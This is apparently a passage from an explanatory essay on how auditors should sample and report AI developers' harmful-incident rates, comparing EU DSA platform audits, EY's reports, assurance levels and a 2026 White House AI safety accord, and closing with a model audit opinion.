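An auditor giving this kind of opinion on the invented developer would confirm its reported rate, because the division is correct. A 0.1 percent check would catch a counting error of more than 20 entries. The sample suggests that about 4,000 entries are false and that the list omits another 12,800 incidents, but these are all labeling errors, which EY's opinion excludes.

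Meta's prevalence figure was better protected because its reviewers labeled random samples of views, not just content that software had flagged. Reviewers' mistakes could still distort it. By the correction formula given earlier, if the measured rate is 2.5 per 10,000 and reviewers miss half of the hate speech, the true rate is 5 per 10,000. If they miss none but wrongly label 1 in 10,000 harmless views as hate speech, the true rate is 1.5. EY's opinion would have been the same in either case.

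Instagram's figures suggest how large such errors can be. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on the platform at 0.09–0.11 percent, up from 0.06–0.07 percent. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. If the new labels are right and the content did not change, the earlier figure was about a third too low, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

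EY stated its exclusion openly, and accountants have no special skill in recognizing hate speech. But an AI auditor who copied it would leave out the most important part of the work.

Barnett's review of YouTube's Violative View Rate covers the sampling method, but he lacked the data to check the calculations and did not evaluate the quality of the human reviews. He still thought reviewers' errors were unlikely to be common, because YouTube lets reviewers consult colleagues, gives them feedback and allows 14 days for corrections. These practices probably help, but he cites no measured error rate.

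Barnett also concluded that there was very little uncertainty about the level of violations on YouTube, because the margin of error was small, about an eighteenth of the estimate. That margin covers only sampling error. The relative change at Instagram that Meta attributed to labeling was about ten times as large as YouTube's relative margin.

### What EU law requires of platform audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits, including one on sampling. The regulation does not cover AI developers as such, although its recitals mention chat functions that platforms build on large language models. Most of its rules have a direct equivalent in an incident-rate audit.

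| Rule for platform audits | Equivalent in the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Choose the sample size and method without interference from the company (Article 12) | The auditor draws the sample with random numbers the developer cannot predict |
| Make the sample representative of the whole period, considering changes to the service (Article 12) | Strata for weeks and model versions |
| Justify the sample size and method in the report (Article 12) | The calculation behind the 20,000 conversations |
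| Describe the planned methods, including the materiality threshold (Article 10) | The tolerable rate of 10 per 10,000 |
| Assess whether published information is free from material error or omission (Article 10) | Testing the log for missed incidents |

The regulation also requires the auditor to apply the risk model from financial auditing to each obligation. The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute.

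Article 12 sets no minimum sample size, no maximum error rate and no equivalent of the 5 percent risk. A recital suggests that auditors could identify the margin of error and justify why it is acceptable. Another recommends tests that independently reproduce a company's accuracy indicators, which is what an incident-rate audit does. But recitals only explain a regulation, and the article itself does not require a margin of error.

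### What the published EU audits covered

The first DSA audit reports came out in late 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, went through most of them and found no sign of broad empirical testing. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because of ongoing Commission investigations. For the other provisions, it used the text of the law as its criteria, along with Meta's own definitions where these existed. For example, Meta defined handling complaints "without undue delay" as 72 hours. An auditor who accepts such a definition tests only whether the company meets its own standard, as in the invented audit.

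Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), written by EY, has a much broader exclusion. EY examined some aspects of YouTube's algorithms but gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of its algorithmic systems. An AI auditor who used the same clause would have almost nothing left to give an opinion on. EY also restricted the report to Google and the regulators, and stated that YouTube's users should not rely on it. A published incident rate is meant for the public, so an opinion on it needs to be written for the public too.

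When auditors criticized moderation, they were mostly judging procedures or disclosure. Meta (2024) reported that its auditor wanted more detail in its transparency report, such as a breakdown of moderation measures by type of violation. KPMG (2025), which audits platforms itself, found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation obligations, especially those on complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse. Readers cannot infer from a negative opinion on complaint handling how many moderation decisions were wrong.

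Readers depend on the platforms' own figures for error rates, and those figures are hard to interpret. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), YouTube reported near-zero recall for its automated moderation of users' content but near-perfect recall for ads. A gap that wide may come from different definitions as much as from different performance.

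Three researchers at Meta explain part of the problem. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the DSA makes platforms publish an accuracy indicator but neither defines accuracy nor requires a target set in advance. With a target, outsiders could sometimes prove that a platform had missed it, using only its own records. If D is the number of removals, R the number later reversed on appeal, and b the promised maximum error rate, the platform has missed its target whenever

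(1 − ε) × R / D > b

where ε is the highest plausible share of reversals that did not correct a real mistake. In their example, a platform removes a million items, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has promised an error rate of at most 3 percent. It has missed the target unless more than 36 percent of those reversals were not genuine corrections. The people who appeal do not have to be typical, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only make the true error rate higher.

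The same reasoning applies to incidents. In the earlier example with two lists, user complaints revealed 180 incidents missing from the developer's list. That is far too few to settle whether the total exceeds 40,000, and Agarwal and colleagues stress that failing to find a contradiction does not validate a figure. But if the opinion states the tolerable rate, later complaints can still prove the opinion wrong. Repeating this check does not raise the risk of a false alarm, because it involves no sampling.

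### Altered and withheld logs

An auditor who samples a log has to assume that the log is genuine. How far the auditor can test this depends on their access, which Brundage and colleagues describe with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

AAL-1 is the best of current practice and the recommended baseline for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge one system. At AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

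The auditor in the invented example has roughly AAL-2 access but examines only one figure. The auditor copies the scores and flags, draws the sample, and compares the log with other records. Ruling out altered or withheld logs would require AAL-4, so no auditor can honestly promise to do so today.

For example, suppose the developer says the half million replies missing from the invented log were requests that failed before the model answered, and supplies error records to prove it. But those records also come from the developer. At five replies per conversation, the missing replies could make up 100,000 conversations. If a fifth of those were incidents, the developer would have hidden 20,000 incidents, as many as it reported. The auditor's 300 test conversations would not expose this, because they were harmless and a developer removing dangerous conversations would have no reason to remove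 them.

Editing is even harder to detect, because replacing a dangerous reply with a refusal would leave every count unchanged. The developer could give the auditor a cryptographic hash of each day's log that night, which would expose later edits but not those made before the hash was computed. Until better methods exist, the opinion should list the checks the auditor made and state plainly that they do not rule out deception.

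### The White House commitments

Six companies will soon need auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The dates followed in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do by 31 December 2026:

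- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

None of these commitments mentions sampling, an error limit or a level of risk. The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, so a company could satisfy it with an examination like EY's, without anyone testing its incident rate. Sampling rules could still come from the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. For now, Article 12 of the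 EU regulation seems to be the closest to a binding sampling rule, but it applies to platforms.

Auditors have criticized the accord too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who may carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favorable report. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business relationships, explain their methods and face independent quality review. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

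Both have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells AI assurance, and strict qualifications would keep out some of its cheaper competitors. But the criticism still holds, because the dated commitments do not distinguish an auditor who reads 60 conversations from one who reads 20,000 and will cost far more.

A further problem is that developers choose and pay their own auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that after the first round of EU audits, the social network X replaced FTI Consulting, whose report had been relatively critical, while the other platforms kept their auditors. Other auditors will have noticed the change, though its timing does not prove that the criticism was the reason. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and urgent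 work on other ways to pay auditors. At a minimum, the opinion should disclose who paid for the audit.

### A model opinion

The EU regulation allows three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. The auditor needs reasonable assurance that the rate is within the limit to give a positive conclusion, or that it exceeds the limit to give a negative one. The invented result fits none of the three, because its bounds of 5.6 and 10.2 per 10,000 fall on either side of the limit of 10. Article 8 then requires an explanation of why the auditor could not reach reasonable assurance.

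The auditor should avoid softer wording, such as "we found no evidence that the rate exceeds 10". It would be true here, but it would also be true of almost any sample too small to detect a higher rate.

The opinion also needs an allowance for reviewers' mistakes, because the projection assumed that every label was correct. Suppose reviewers recognized 90 of the 100 known incidents the auditor had secretly planted. Dividing by 0.9 raises the estimate from 7.2 to 8.0 and the upper bound from 10.2 to 11.3. The true share of incidents that reviewers recognize could plausibly be as low as 82 percent, which would put the upper bound at about 12. Dividing by 0.9 would change the result from a pass to a fail for any unadjusted bound between 9 and 10, so the plan has to specify which bound the auditor will compare with the limit.

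The example opinion below begins with the conclusion. In this example, the quarter ran from April to June, the developer updated its model after week 10, and the plan named the simulation method for the bounds.

> The developer reported 5 incidents per 10,000 conversations for 1 April to 30 June, which is probably too low. The evidence does not establish whether the true rate was above 10 per 10,000, the tolerable rate set before the audit began. This opinion covers the 40 million conversations in the developer's log. A conversation counts as one incident if at least one reply gives instructions specific enough to help someone injure themselves or another person. The developer wrote this definition, and the auditor gives no opinion on whether it is broad enough. Independent reviewers read 20,000 conversations drawn at random from three groups and found 258 incidents. Experts re-read every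 conversation that reviewers called an incident, to remove false alarms. After weighting, the estimated rate is 7.2 per 10,000, or about 28,800 incidents, with a lower bound of 5.6 and an upper bound of 10.2, each at a 5 percent risk. These figures assume that reviewers recognized every incident, but in a test they recognized 90 of 100. If they missed the same share of real incidents, the estimate is 8.0 and the upper bound about 11.3, before allowing for uncertainty in the test itself. The estimated rate is 5.0 for version A of the system, used until 9 June, and 14.5 for version B, used from 10 June, but the sample for version B is too small to show that its rate was above 10. This opinion does not forecast either version's rate after 30 June. It excludes 4 million requests from customers whose contracts forbid logging and 1.5 million from conversations that users deleted. The developer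 attributes another 0.5 million missing replies to failed requests, which the auditor checked only against the developer's own records. The auditor compared the log with the gateway's counts and looked for 300 test conversations in it, but these checks do not rule out the possibility that the developer altered or withheld records. The developer chose and paid the auditor, who has sold it no other services and intends this opinion for the public.
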